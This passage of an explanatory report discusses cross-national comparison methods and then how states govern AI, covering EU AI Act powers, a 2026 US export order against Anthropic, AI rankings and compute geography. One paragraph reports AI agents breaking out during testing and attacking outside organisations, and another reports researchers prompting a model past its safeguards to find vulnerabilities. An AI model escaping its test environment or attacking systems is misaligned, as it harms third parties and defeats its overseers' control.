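The Philippines also had an invitation, as a former American colony with American bases and privileged access to the American market, but it is now far poorer than South Korea and Taiwan. An invitation alone therefore doesn't explain the difference. South Korea and Taiwan both broke up their landlords' estates within a few years of the Second World War, while the Philippines did so on a much smaller scale. Brenner would have looked for an explanation roughly here. Land reform may be only part of the answer, because the three countries also differed in schooling, in how their governments controlled credit and in who had colonised them. Finding any of these possible explanations still requires comparing countries.

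A defender of Wallerstein can point out that South Korea and Taiwan together have about 75 million people, around 1% of the world's population. He claimed that only a few countries can rise at a time, and two small successes do not refute that. China, with roughly a sixth of the world's population, is a harder test. It would also be a stretch to keep calling South Korea and Taiwan semi-peripheral, because wages and profits in their leading industries are high and few competitors can copy what they do, which is how Wallerstein described core production. A defender would do better to concede that both have moved most of the way to the core, and that the theory explains why the hierarchy exists better than it explains which countries rise within it.

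### Galton's problem

Galton's problem is the statistical version of the complaint that countries are not separate cases. In the late 1880s, the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a study of marriage customs in about 350 societies, which showed that certain customs tended to occur together. Francis Galton asked how many of the societies had developed their customs independently. If one people had copied another, or both had inherited a custom from common ancestors, Tylor was counting the same event twice.

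An invented example shows how much it can matter. A researcher has data on 40 countries, which fall into 8 blocs of 5. Within a bloc, the correlation between any two countries' scores is 0.5, and there is no correlation between blocs. Give each score a variance of 1. If the five countries in a bloc were unrelated, the sum of their scores would have a variance of 5. But each of the five is tied to four others, which adds 5 × 4 × 0.5 = 10 and makes the variance 15. The average of all 40 scores is therefore three times as variable as it would be with unrelated countries. Its precision is that of a much smaller sample:

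$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m - 1)\rho} = \frac{40}{1 + 4 \times 0.5} \approx 13$$

Here *n* is the number of countries, *m* the size of each bloc and *ρ* the correlation within it. The researcher would have all 40 cases if the correlation were zero, and 8 if the countries in each bloc were identical.

A researcher who ignores the blocs will be overconfident, because the true standard error is √3, or about 1.7, times the one they report. A result that seems to lie three standard errors from zero is really about 1.7 away, which is below the usual threshold of about two.

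The formula applies to an average. Most cross-national studies instead test whether two variables, such as schooling and income, are correlated, and the loss of cases then depends on how much both variables cluster within blocs. If each has a within-bloc correlation of 0.5, the denominator is 1 + 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2, which leaves about 20 cases. If schooling is the same throughout each bloc, the number falls back to 13.

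### How many published findings survive

Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023), in *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, looked at how often researchers account for this non-independence and whether doing so changes their results. They first found that countries that are close together, or whose languages are related, resemble each other in income, inequality and values. Geographic and linguistic closeness often explained more than half of the variation between countries.

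They then took 100 of the most-cited cross-national articles, half on economic development and half on cultural values, and recorded all 4,308 analyses in them. About 42% of the development articles and 8% of the values articles tried at least once to control for ties between countries. Only about 5% of the individual development analyses and 1% of the individual values analyses did so. Articles in more prestigious journals were, if anything, less likely to try, and there was no sign of improvement over time.

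The next step was a simulation. The team generated data for 236 imaginary nations in which two variables each clustered by geography but had no effect on each other. A sound method should report a false link about 5% of the time. With strong clustering in both variables, common methods did much worse:

| Method | False links found |
| --- | --- |
| No control | up to 77% |
| Controlling for latitude or longitude | more than 50% |
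| Controlling for continent | 35% |
| Letting nearby countries vary together in the model | 23% |
| Controlling for the average of neighbours within 2,000 km | 6% |

The method in the last row often misses moderate links that do exist. The team preferred the method in the row above, which catches more of the real links, and used it along with a similar method for related languages.

Finally, they re-ran 12 published findings. They could get data for 47 of the 100 articles, and kept trying to reproduce the headline correlations until they had reproduced 12, with between 28 and 103 observations each. Six of the 12 held up. For the other six, the range of plausible estimates now included zero. Four of the six findings about values held up, compared with two of the six about development.

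Half is a worrying share, though the sample is too small to say much about the literature. The team mostly tested the simplest version of each finding, without the controls its original authors later added. An estimate whose range includes zero may still be right, since there may be too little data to rule out zero.

Other researchers doubt that the remedy should be routine. Akaliyski argued in a commentary that such controls can introduce bias where there was none. For example, colonisers spread their languages, so a study of how colonial rule affected later incomes may remove part of that effect if it controls for shared language. *Non-Independence of Nations* (2025) develops the point with simulations in which automatic controls sometimes remove bias or make the estimate more precise, but sometimes do nothing, make it less precise or create new bias. In their *Reply to* Akaliyski, Claessens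 and colleagues say the commentary overstates the danger. The two sides may disagree less than this suggests, because in *Controls for non-independence should reflect the data-generating process* the team defends its preferred models on the grounds that they build in explicit assumptions about how countries came to resemble each other.

### Why a better regression does not settle it

All of this seems to vindicate Wallerstein, but the statistical remedy would probably not satisfy him. It treats ties between countries as a nuisance to remove before the analysis starts, whereas world-systems theorists think researchers should study the ties themselves.

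The remedy also measures ties that interest world-systems theorists little. Claessens and colleagues used the distance between capitals and the closeness of languages. Neither measure shows who owns a country's mines or buys its coffee, so Ghana and Switzerland would count as almost unrelated however much cocoa they traded. The team acknowledges that it did not simulate shared histories of colonialism and capitalism, and that these would need further controls.

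Adding trade and ownership data would help, but Galton's problem is usually about ties that make countries alike, while ties between core and periphery are supposed to make them different. Suppose that the 40 countries form 20 pairs, each with one rich country and one poor supplier, and that the correlation within a pair is −0.5. The formula now gives 40 / (1 − 0.5) = 80 effective cases, twice the number of countries. This is correct for estimating the average, which becomes more precise because high and low scores cancel out. But if one country is rich partly because the other is poor, a researcher who is reassured by the larger number has overlooked that dependence, which is the most important fact about the data.

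Go takes the objection furthest. He asks the reader to imagine a young sociologist who, fifteen years on, wants to explain the Arab Spring, the wave of uprisings that began in Tunisia in 2010. She lists the countries that had a revolution and those that didn't, and looks for something that only the first group had. She leaves out the news from Tunisia because people in all the countries had heard it, so it can't explain the difference. Yet without that news there might have been no uprising in Egypt. Comparing cases misses a cause that reaches all of them, even when none of the outcomes could have happened without it.

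He concludes that "The global is not a variable" and recommends much more description of how places are connected. The example is convincing, but the conclusion goes too far. Some global influences vary in strength from country to country, and a researcher can measure them, for example by how much a country exports or owes. Only the influences that reach every country equally need another method.

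### If there is only one system

Those influences raise a problem for Wallerstein too. If the world is a single system, researchers have nothing to compare it with, so they cannot check whether it would have made some countries poor under different conditions. In the earlier example, putting all 40 countries into one bloc with a correlation of 0.5 leaves about two effective cases for estimating the average. Differences between the countries remain as clear as before, because anything that moves them all together cancels out when one country's result is subtracted from another's. A researcher could still learn why one country does better than another, but not what drives the results of the group as a whole.

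The American sociologist Charles Tilly offered a way around this problem in *Big Structures, Large Processes, Huge Comparisons* (1984). He called it encompassing comparison. The researcher starts with the whole system, selects several places within it and explains their differences by their relationships to the whole. For example, a researcher could treat Poland and Holland as the two ends of one grain trade and ask how each country's position affected it. This method suits dependency theory well. But the researcher has to assume at the start that the system exists, so the comparison can't show that it does. Tilly himself also warned that researchers using this method can easily end up explaining the parts by what the whole needs.

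McMichael thinks that Wallerstein fixed his unit of analysis too early. In the abstract of the article that first set out his alternative, "incorporated comparison", he criticises both modernisation theory and world-systems theory for deciding in advance what the units are. In incorporated comparison, cases are comparable because history has connected them, and the whole takes shape as the parts affect one another. *Incorporating Comparison in Ontological Encounters* (McMichael 2019) still starts by giving up the assumption that the units are independent.

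McMichael's account of free trade shows how the method works. In the nineteenth century, Britain used the gold standard, which tied each currency to a fixed amount of gold, to bring the world into one market. Governments had to manage a national currency to take part, and many brought in tariffs and labour laws to protect people from the effects. McMichael argues that national economies were partly a product of this process. He compares it with the globalisation of the late twentieth century, when governments removed many of those protections, and treats the second episode as growing out of the crisis of the first. A researcher who began with a list of nation-states would have taken for granted units that the world market helped to create. The method's weakness is that it is hard to imagine a result that would count against it, because the researcher settles on the units and the story together.

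The sociologists Christopher Chase-Dunn and Thomas Hall kept the world-system as their unit and looked for more examples. Since a "world" need not cover the planet, there have been many. Hall (2014), in *Toward Comparative Globalizations*, dates the earliest to the Neolithic or before, some twelve thousand years ago. The best evidence comes from the Americas, which had almost no contact with Africa, Europe and Asia before 1492 and so provide a nearly independent comparison. Hall reports that societies on both sides went through similar sequences of change over similar lengths of time. Frank, in his later work with Barry Gills, argued instead for a single world system that has been expanding for five thousand years. If they are right, many of the Old World cases count as one.

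This is probably the best of the answers, because evidence could prove it wrong. It works for general questions, such as whether systems with many rival states expand faster than empires. It is less useful for questions about capitalism, since only one capitalist system has ever covered the globe. Researchers can compare that system's earlier and later phases, as Arrighi did, but each phase inherits a great deal from the one before, so Galton's problem recurs across time instead of geography.

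Go's own answer is that researchers should stop dividing relationships at the border and treating the halves as separate things, a habit he calls "analytic bifurcation". Tilly is his main example. In a book on how European states formed, Tilly said that the national state had beaten its rivals, including empires, by the late nineteenth century. But Britain and France ruled vast empires at the time. Tilly could call them national states only by treating their colonies as external, although both governments claimed sovereignty over those colonies and fought wars to keep them. If the colonies count as part of the state, the national state won in Western Europe only after the Second World War, which changes the event historians have to explain.

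Go wants researchers to follow connections wherever they lead. They could trace the coffee served in England's coffeehouses back to the people who grew and traded it in Yemen and Ethiopia, instead of asking why lively public debate arose in those coffeehouses and not elsewhere. Researchers find links this way that a comparison would miss, but they can't tell how much each link mattered, such as whether Londoners would have argued just as much over tea.

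### What is left of the critique

Skocpol and Brenner found too many exceptions to sustain the claim that a country's place in the world-system determines its class structure, government and chances of growth. Arrighi, himself a world-systems theorist, conceded much of the point. Comparing countries also remains the best way to find out why two of them responded differently to the same pressure.

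The part of the case that holds up is its warning that countries are not independent cases, and that comparing them cannot reveal a cause they all share. For example, Singapore held back new data centres between 2019 and 2022, and much of the demand moved across the strait to Johor, in Malaysia. A table of the two countries would show Malaysia succeeding where Singapore had stalled, even though Singapore's stall partly caused Malaysia's success. Comparing Johor with Batam, an Indonesian island also close to Singapore that attracted much less of the demand, could still show what Malaysia did better. But it would not explain why so many foreign companies wanted a site near Singapore.

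## What does taking the state as the unit explain about AI, and what does it hide?

Singapore could push data centres towards Malaysia because a state decides what anyone may build on its territory. Companies have no equivalent power. A state can pass binding laws, collect taxes, wage war and shut a company down, and a company exists only because a state registered it. When an AI developer and a customer dispute a contract, a court settles the matter and can seize the loser's assets. Only states can sign a treaty on AI, though companies can lobby over it. The state is therefore the natural place to start when finding out what AI companies have to do, as opposed to what they have promised.

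To use these powers on a particular company, a state needs a legal ground for claiming authority over it. In 2026 the European Union and the United States both acted against companies that build the most capable models, but on different grounds. The EU relied on the sale of models in its market, while the US relied on the export of American technology, which it stretched to cover foreigners typing questions into a chatbot.

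### The EU's powers over foreign developers

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, has been able to enforce the parts of the AI Act that deal with general-purpose models. As The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* explains, its powers cover any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three powers, which the Commission's AI Office would normally use in this order:

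- Under Article 91, it can demand technical documents, summaries of training data and other records.
- Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that extends to source code.
- Under Article 93, it can order a company to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw or recall it.

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Refusing to provide information or access can cost up to 1% or €7.5 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, 3% would be more than €9 billion. Because the percentage applies to worldwide turnover, a large company can face a large fine even if it sells little in Europe.

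The first big test concerns AI agents that attacked other organisations. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic said that its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The Commission asked both companies for information in October. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or be delayed until January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the replies.

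The Act may not cover the two incidents, because it exempts research and both happened during tests. Lawyers were already contesting its reach on these grounds in October, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment. If the lawyers are right, a developer could harm a European organisation while testing a model and fall outside these rules, because they were written for models on the market.

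The AI Office also has few staff. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that its evaluation unit had 36 people when the powers took effect. Christoph cites a recommendation that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. A unit of 36 depends heavily on what companies choose to tell it, and the European Commission calls technical dialogue with developers its "first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

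The EU is also hard to fit into an analysis that takes the state as the unit, because it isn't a state. National authorities enforce its data protection law, and Christoph notes that enforcement has been slow and uneven across the 27 countries. For general-purpose models, however, the Commission imposes the fines itself. A country-by-country study of AI regulation would list the 27 members but leave out the Commission, which can also recall a model.

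### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected partners who defend computer systems. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable into identifying software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit one. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, reports that Amazon was apparently the "trusted partner" whose warning had alarmed the White House.

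The two sides give different accounts of what happened next. David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that it refused. A senior official told Politico of "begging them for hours", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow problem, and that the flaws Fable had found were minor and already known.

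At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. From then on, it needed a licence before any foreign national could use either model, whether they were in Paris or in Anthropic's own offices. The company could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so within hours it cut off everyone, including American users, whom the order did not cover.

Commerce used export controls, which lawmakers designed for trade and which normally stop goods such as advanced chips, or the know-how to make them, from leaving the country. With an "is informed" letter, Commerce can impose a licence requirement on one company immediately, without the public consultation that a new rule would need. It had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that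 Commerce took two new steps with Fable when it treated a model as something it could control and treated remote use of the model as an export. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce had said that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members didn't think the law already covered it.

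The legal argument depends on the meaning of "release". Under the export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. But someone who asks Fable a question sees the answer, not the weights, which are the numbers that make up the model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares this with object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Showing object code to a foreigner is not an export under the rules, even though a skilled engineer can partly work out the source code from it. Commerce could answer that a rival laboratory can send a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the replies, which Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of doing. The comparison with object code is therefore weaker for a laboratory copying at scale than for an ordinary user.

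The order's breadth is harder to defend. One of the two provisions Commerce relied on concerns military intelligence in listed countries such as China and Russia, yet the order also covered Canadians. On 23 June, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order struck down.

Commerce began easing the controls on 26 June, when a second letter exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that every model the company tested, including several of its own older ones, could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it still trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time and also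 interrupts harmless programming more often. It promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to work alongside the government's testers and a "significant compute allocation".

The order seems to have changed how other companies behave. On the day of the second letter, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and by 8 July the administration had approved a broad release. Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the United States now in effect licenses frontier models, although a presidential order of 2 June had expressly disclaimed doing so. The administration reportedly finished a "voluntary framework" for model releases in August but declined to publish it, and it was still unpublished in October when Conner wrote *The Many Open Questions*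 (2026). Conner works for a think tank that opposes the administration, but the main facts are not in dispute, since OpenAI itself announced the government's request. It is less certain that OpenAI would have refused the request if nothing had happened to Anthropic.

This is a very strong case for taking the state as the unit of analysis. Hundreds of millions of people lost a product overnight, and nobody could have predicted it from changes in the company's finances, its chips or what its customers wanted.

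Critics draw the opposite lesson from the reversal. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) argues that the ban was hard to sustain while people could get comparable capabilities elsewhere. The argument has some merit, because one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities was Kimi K2.7, made by the Chinese company Moonshot, and the Commerce Department can't recall a Chinese model by sending a letter. But the government also had a simpler reason to lift the ban, since Anthropic had by then agreed to most of what it wanted.

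The June order took effect within hours without a physical chokepoint, such as a shipment with serial numbers. Fable ran only on servers that Anthropic and its cloud partners controlled, so the company itself was the chokepoint. R Street, a free-market think tank, holds that export controls only work where a physical chokepoint exists. That argument is much stronger for models whose weights anyone can download, because the developer can no longer switch those off.

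### How rankings assign companies to countries

It is also unclear what it means for a model like Fable 5 to belong to a country. Anthropic is American, but it employed enough foreign researchers that Rozenshtein worried about who would be left to fix the problem. Its customers reach its models partly through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which have data centres in many countries. A national AI ranking has to count all of this under one country.

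Most rankings are composite indices. Stanford University's Global AI Vibrancy Tool, for instance, combines dozens of indicators under headings such as research, the economy and infrastructure, and lets users change the weights. The usual method is to put each indicator on a common scale, multiply it by a weight and add up the results. In a simple version, country *c* gets

$$S_c = 100 \times \sum_i w_i \, \frac{x_{ic}}{\max(x_i)}$$

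where $x_{ic}$ is the country's figure for indicator *i*, $\max(x_i)$ is the highest figure any country has, and the weights $w_i$ add up to 1.

The following index is invented, with three countries and three indicators.

| | Weight | Country A | Country B | Country C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Models released | 0.5 | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| AI engineers | 0.3 | 6,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Data-centre capacity (megawatts) | 0.2 | 500 | 400 | 1,000 |

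Country A wins with 78 points, against 68 for B and 23 for C. If the index gave engineers a weight of 0.5 and models 0.3, B would win by 76 to 70. Critics of rankings usually focus on how the choice of weights can change the winner. This is a fair complaint, but readers can at least see the weights and argue about them.

Each country's count also depends on the rule for assigning models to countries, which is easier to miss. Suppose one company produced eight of A's 20 models, and it has its headquarters in A, its engineers in B and its chips in C. The index could credit those eight models to any of the three countries.

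| Where the eight models count | A | B | C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Headquarters | 78 | 68 | 23 |
| Engineers' workplace | 58 | 88 | 23 |
| Location of the chips | 78 | 88 | 56 |

In the last row, reassigning the eight models from A to C gives B 20 more points and the lead, although nothing in B has changed. This happens because the index scores each country's model count against the highest count, which has fallen from 20 to 12. B's higher score is therefore not evidence that its national strategy is working.

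Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company, so its models could count as British, American or both. If they count for both countries, the sum of the national counts exceeds the number of models that exist. Dividing each model among countries by share of staff avoids this double counting, but someone still has to justify counting staff and not shareholders.

Rankings can still usefully compare governments when their indicators describe a country's government or institutions, such as whether it has an AI law, how much public money it spends on research or how many computer scientists its universities train. Problems arise when an index counts companies' products as a national achievement. Anyone measuring national computing power must likewise choose whether to count chips by where they are or by who owns them.

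### The AI race as a game with two players

When rankings put the United States and China first and second, people naturally speak of a race. This explanation treats the two countries as the only players and assumes that each acts as if one person were deciding for it. It also assumes that both are heading for the same finish line, usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people. Finally, it assumes that finishing first brings an advantage the loser can't easily undo, and that a success for a country's companies is a success for the country.

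A hypothetical game shows how much depends on these assumptions. The United States and China can each be cautious or race. Each cell gives the United States' payoff first, then China's.

| | China is cautious | China races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **United States is cautious** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **United States races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Let *p* be the probability the United States assigns to China racing. Caution is then worth 4(1 − *p*) + *p* = 4 − 3*p* to the United States, and racing is worth 3(1 − *p*) + 2*p* = 3 − *p*. Caution is the better choice as long as *p* is below one half. Anyone who can raise Washington's estimate from 40% to 60% can therefore change its best policy from caution to racing, even if nothing about China has changed. If Beijing reasons the same way, it may race in response, as Washington predicted.

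Suppose that racing against a cautious rival is worth 5 instead of 3, because the winner gains lasting dominance. Racing is then worth 5 − 3*p*, which is always more than the 4 − 3*p* from caution, so the United States should race whatever it believes about China. There are therefore two separate disputes, one about how large the prize is and one about what China is doing.

Companies have tried to influence the answer to both. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* collects examples that go back almost a decade:

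- In 2017, according to the New Yorker, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions of dollars to keep up. One official later decided that this had been a sales pitch.
- In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones.
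- In 2024, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website which warned that a Californian safety bill would "let China take the lead on AI".
- In January 2025, the chief executive of Scale AI, which sells to the Pentagon, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that America must win "the AI War".
- OpenAI's submission on the government's AI Action Plan that year mentioned China more than 30 times and brought it into every proposal.

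These examples show that companies used the story and stood to gain from it, but they are weaker evidence that companies caused the policy. American alarm dates from 2017, when the Chinese government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and defence officials had their own reasons to worry. The companies also disagreed about policy. Anthropic has cited competition with China as a reason to restrict chip exports, whereas Nvidia has argued that America wins by selling its technology widely. If the same story supports both policies, it can't by itself explain which one a government picks. Transformer discloses that its main funder is the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, which the article names among the groups that shaped the Biden administration's thinking.

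China does not fit the model especially well. Its main national blueprint, the AI+ Initiative, is about spreading AI through industry and never mentions AGI. Its five-year plan, published in March 2026, mentions only exploring ways to develop general AI. Transformer adds that Beijing has made no concerted attempt to centralise computing power, which a state-led dash for AGI would probably require. Several Chinese companies say they want to build AGI, but they have had far less money. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Official documents are imperfect evidence of what a government intends, particularly one that keeps its military plans secret.

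The United States does not act as a single competitor in the AI race either. The White House disavowed licensing on 2 June, and ten days later the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement that took two of the country's most capable models off the market. Meanwhile the Pentagon was fighting Anthropic in court, and the defence secretary celebrated the Commerce order. A race between states could explain the ban on foreign users as an attempt to protect the American lead, but it explains less well why the government was at odds with one of its own leading companies.

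Still, the race is more real than it was in 2017, because governments now act on it. The Trump administration subtitled its AI Action Plan "Winning the Race". In December 2025 the president signed an order against burdensome state-level AI laws so that the country "wins the AI race", according to the law firm DWT (2025). Just Security reports that large technology companies welcomed the Action Plan, as did some people who worry about AI safety, though with reservations. At a conference in Shanghai in summer 2025, a Chinese participant said that the plan's opening line about a race for global dominance made it harder for people in China to argue for guardrails. This is one person's remark, but it describes the mechanism in the game above. If two governments each expect the other to race, both will race and get 2 points each instead of 4, and an observer who sees only the result will conclude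 that they had been racing from the start.

### States and firms as bargaining partners

Scholars of international political economy raise a different objection, that two-country models leave out some of the players. The British scholar Susan Strange argued that states increasingly have to bargain with large companies as well as with each other. In *States and Markets* (1988), she distinguished relational power, the ability to make someone do what they otherwise would not, from structural power, the ability to set the terms on which everyone else has to act. She thought structural power came from four sources: security, production, finance and knowledge. States usually lead on security, but companies can hold much of the other three. In *The Retreat of the State* (1996), she went further and claimed that on many important issues markets had become the masters of governments.

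The June order was a clear case of relational power, since Commerce made Anthropic do something it did not want to do. Structural power better explains the negotiation around it. The government learned of the flaw from Amazon, which finances Anthropic and supplies part of its computing power. Anthropic knew the most about how its safeguards worked, so officials needed its help to fix them. The dispute ended with Anthropic offering the government staff and computing power, and working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a common scale for rating the severity of such flaws. If the government adopts that scale, the companies will have helped decide when it intervenes.

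Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, uses Strange's work to explain why AI governance has been so uneven. Powerful companies help states compete with each other, so governments have a reason to rely on those companies instead of restraining them. Reis also draws on the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who study how states use corporate networks as weapons. The United States, for example, had little reason to regulate the internet jointly with other countries because much of the world's data passed through American companies, which it could use for surveillance.

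On this view, we would expect a government to be more willing to regulate frontier developers when few of them are its own. The EU fits this prediction, since it has few such companies and has passed the stricter law. The June order fits less easily, because Washington used its harshest measure on an American company. Reis could reasonably reply that the order lasted less than three weeks and ended in closer cooperation. But that reply makes the theory nearly impossible to refute, since either leaving a company alone or cracking down and then settling would count as support for it.

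Strange's claim that markets had become the masters of states also looks too strong in 2026. Anthropic publicly disagreed with the order but obeyed it the same evening. A company can bargain over what a state will do next, but Anthropic could not refuse an order already in force without breaking the law.

However, few states could have given that order. A fine of 3% of worldwide turnover deters a company only if leaving the market would cost it more, which is true of the EU but probably not of Kenya. Kenya and the United States are equally sovereign in law, and a study that treats each state as one case will tend to treat them as the same kind of thing. Users in Brazil lost access to Fable 5 in June because of a decision in Washington about a report from Amazon, and Brazil's government had no say in either.

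## How much AI compute does a country have?

The United States has far more AI compute than Kenya, but how much more depends on how chips are assigned to countries. Suppose a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, holds 10,000 Nvidia chips. A Singaporean company runs the building and sells cloud services from it, an American investment firm owns the chips, and a Japanese developer uses them. Counting by location credits the chips to Malaysia, by operator to Singapore, by owner to the United States and by user to Japan. Counting by vendor also credits them to the United States, because Nvidia, an American company, designed and sold them.

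The main published counts differ in the unit they use as well as the rule they follow. Some count cloud regions, some dollars and others chips, and the choice of unit can change the result as much as the rule does.

### Counting by location

A legal reason to count compute by location is that a government can send inspectors to a building on its own territory, whereas enforcing its laws on computers abroad is difficult and other states may object. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) was the first attempt to map the AI chips that anyone can rent from the largest cloud companies.

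A census in October 2023 covered the websites and customer menus of six companies: Amazon, Microsoft and Google from the United States, and Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent from China. Customers of these companies must choose a "region", a cluster of linked data centres near a particular city, to supply their computing. The census found 187 regions in 39 countries. In 30 of those countries, at least one region offered graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip that Nvidia sells for AI.

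China had the most GPU regions, 27 to the United States' 22. But most of the Chinese regions offered nothing newer than the V100, which Nvidia launched in 2017. Eight American regions and one Dutch region had the H100, the most powerful chip at the time. No Chinese region did, because US export controls had covered the H100 from its launch.

The researchers therefore grouped countries by what their chips could do. The "Compute North" was the 17 countries with A100s or H100s, which suit training large models. The "Compute South" was another 13 that had only V100s, which are more useful for running a finished model. The rest of the world was the "Compute Desert". Taiwan's factories make most of the world's AI chips, but it was in the Compute South, with a single region of V100s.

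The census counts a region with a few hundred GPUs the same as one with tens of thousands, which is a serious weakness. Cloud companies keep the real numbers secret, and none of the ten experts the researchers interviewed could or would supply any. The experts generally thought that American regions held more chips of any given type, so the true gap was probably wider than the count suggests. The census also left out Google's own AI chips and private clusters, such as the ones Meta used to train its Llama models. Even so, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has adopted the method because the data are public and cheap to collect. The OECD paper *The geography of AI compute* gives the same warning about quantities.

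### Adding the provider and the chip vendor

In *AI compute sovereignty*, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025) later treated location as only the first of three levels. They asked how much AI compute a country has on its territory, which country's companies own the data centres, and which country's companies supply the chips. They also added three European providers, Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud, bringing the total to nine companies with about 70% of the global market.

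| Level | What a country needs | Countries that have it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Territory | AI compute within its borders | 33, of which 24 have chips suited to training |
| Provider | Data centres at home that a domestic company runs | The United States, China and a handful of European countries |
| Chip vendor | AI chips from a domestic supplier | The United States and China |

The figures for the first two levels come from ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, and those in the last row come from Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs*. Accounts of the study differ slightly on the first level. A New York Times article in the NZ Herald (2025) gives 32 countries and Deloitte gives 34.

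Brazil was the only South American country to pass the first test. Argentina, Chile and Peru had all qualified in 2023, when each had one region with V100s. Those chips were probably still there, but the V100 had become too old to count as AI hardware. China's total also fell, from 27 regions to 22, even though the second census covered more companies.

The EU's standing changes most between the first level and the second. It hosted 27 of the 132 regions with AI chips at the end of 2024, more than the United States with 26 or China with 22. But European companies ran only six regions in the census. American companies ran 87, 63 of them abroad, and Chinese companies ran 39, 19 of them abroad. Together, the United States and China hosted 36% of the regions, while their companies ran 95%.

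This result depends partly on which companies the researchers chose. South Korea can't pass the second test if no Korean company is in the census. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) instead lists individual clusters of Nvidia chips, including 4,000 recent chips at Korea's Naver Cloud and about 1,000 at E2E Networks in India. Germany's JUPITER supercomputer has 23,536. Domestic operators therefore run some compute in more countries than the three-level table suggests, but the amounts are small next to the 200,000 GPUs in Colossus 1, a single data centre that xAI built in Tennessee.

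On the third level, the researchers asked who sells the chips, not who makes them. This matters because the United States would find it much harder to pass a test that required domestic manufacture. Even Chinese cloud companies relied on American chips abroad, where Nvidia supplied 16 of their 19 regions. Voronoi says that American companies' chips account for more than 95% of the world's AI accelerators, but that number is doubtful if it comes from the Oxford census, which didn't count chips.

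### Who operates data centres outside the United States

A count of cloud regions gives every region equal weight. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, weighted data centres by past and planned investment. They searched for projects in 193 countries using the AI search tool Perplexity, then checked the sources by hand. They found 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, all outside the United States, with a reported value of $360 billion. The list stops in the third quarter of 2024.

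| Operator's nationality | Projects | Investment value | AI projects | Value of AI projects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Same as the host country (excluding China) | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | about 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies operated fewer than one in five projects, but these included many of the most expensive ones. In 26 countries, all the money the team could link to American or Chinese operators went to American ones. In eight others, several of them in Africa, it all went to Chinese ones. Only Chile, Kenya, Namibia, Norway and Saudi Arabia had operators from both countries.

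The last row of the table is a big problem because more than half of the projects, with over a third of the value, had no identified operator. Some may have been planned data centres that did not have an operator yet. Leaving these projects out raises the American share of value from 48% to about 75% (48 of the remaining 64). That figure would hold for the whole sample only if the unidentified operators resembled the identified ones. Fewer of the unidentified operators may well be American, because the team started from a list of well-known cloud companies, and a company like Microsoft is easy to recognise in a press release.

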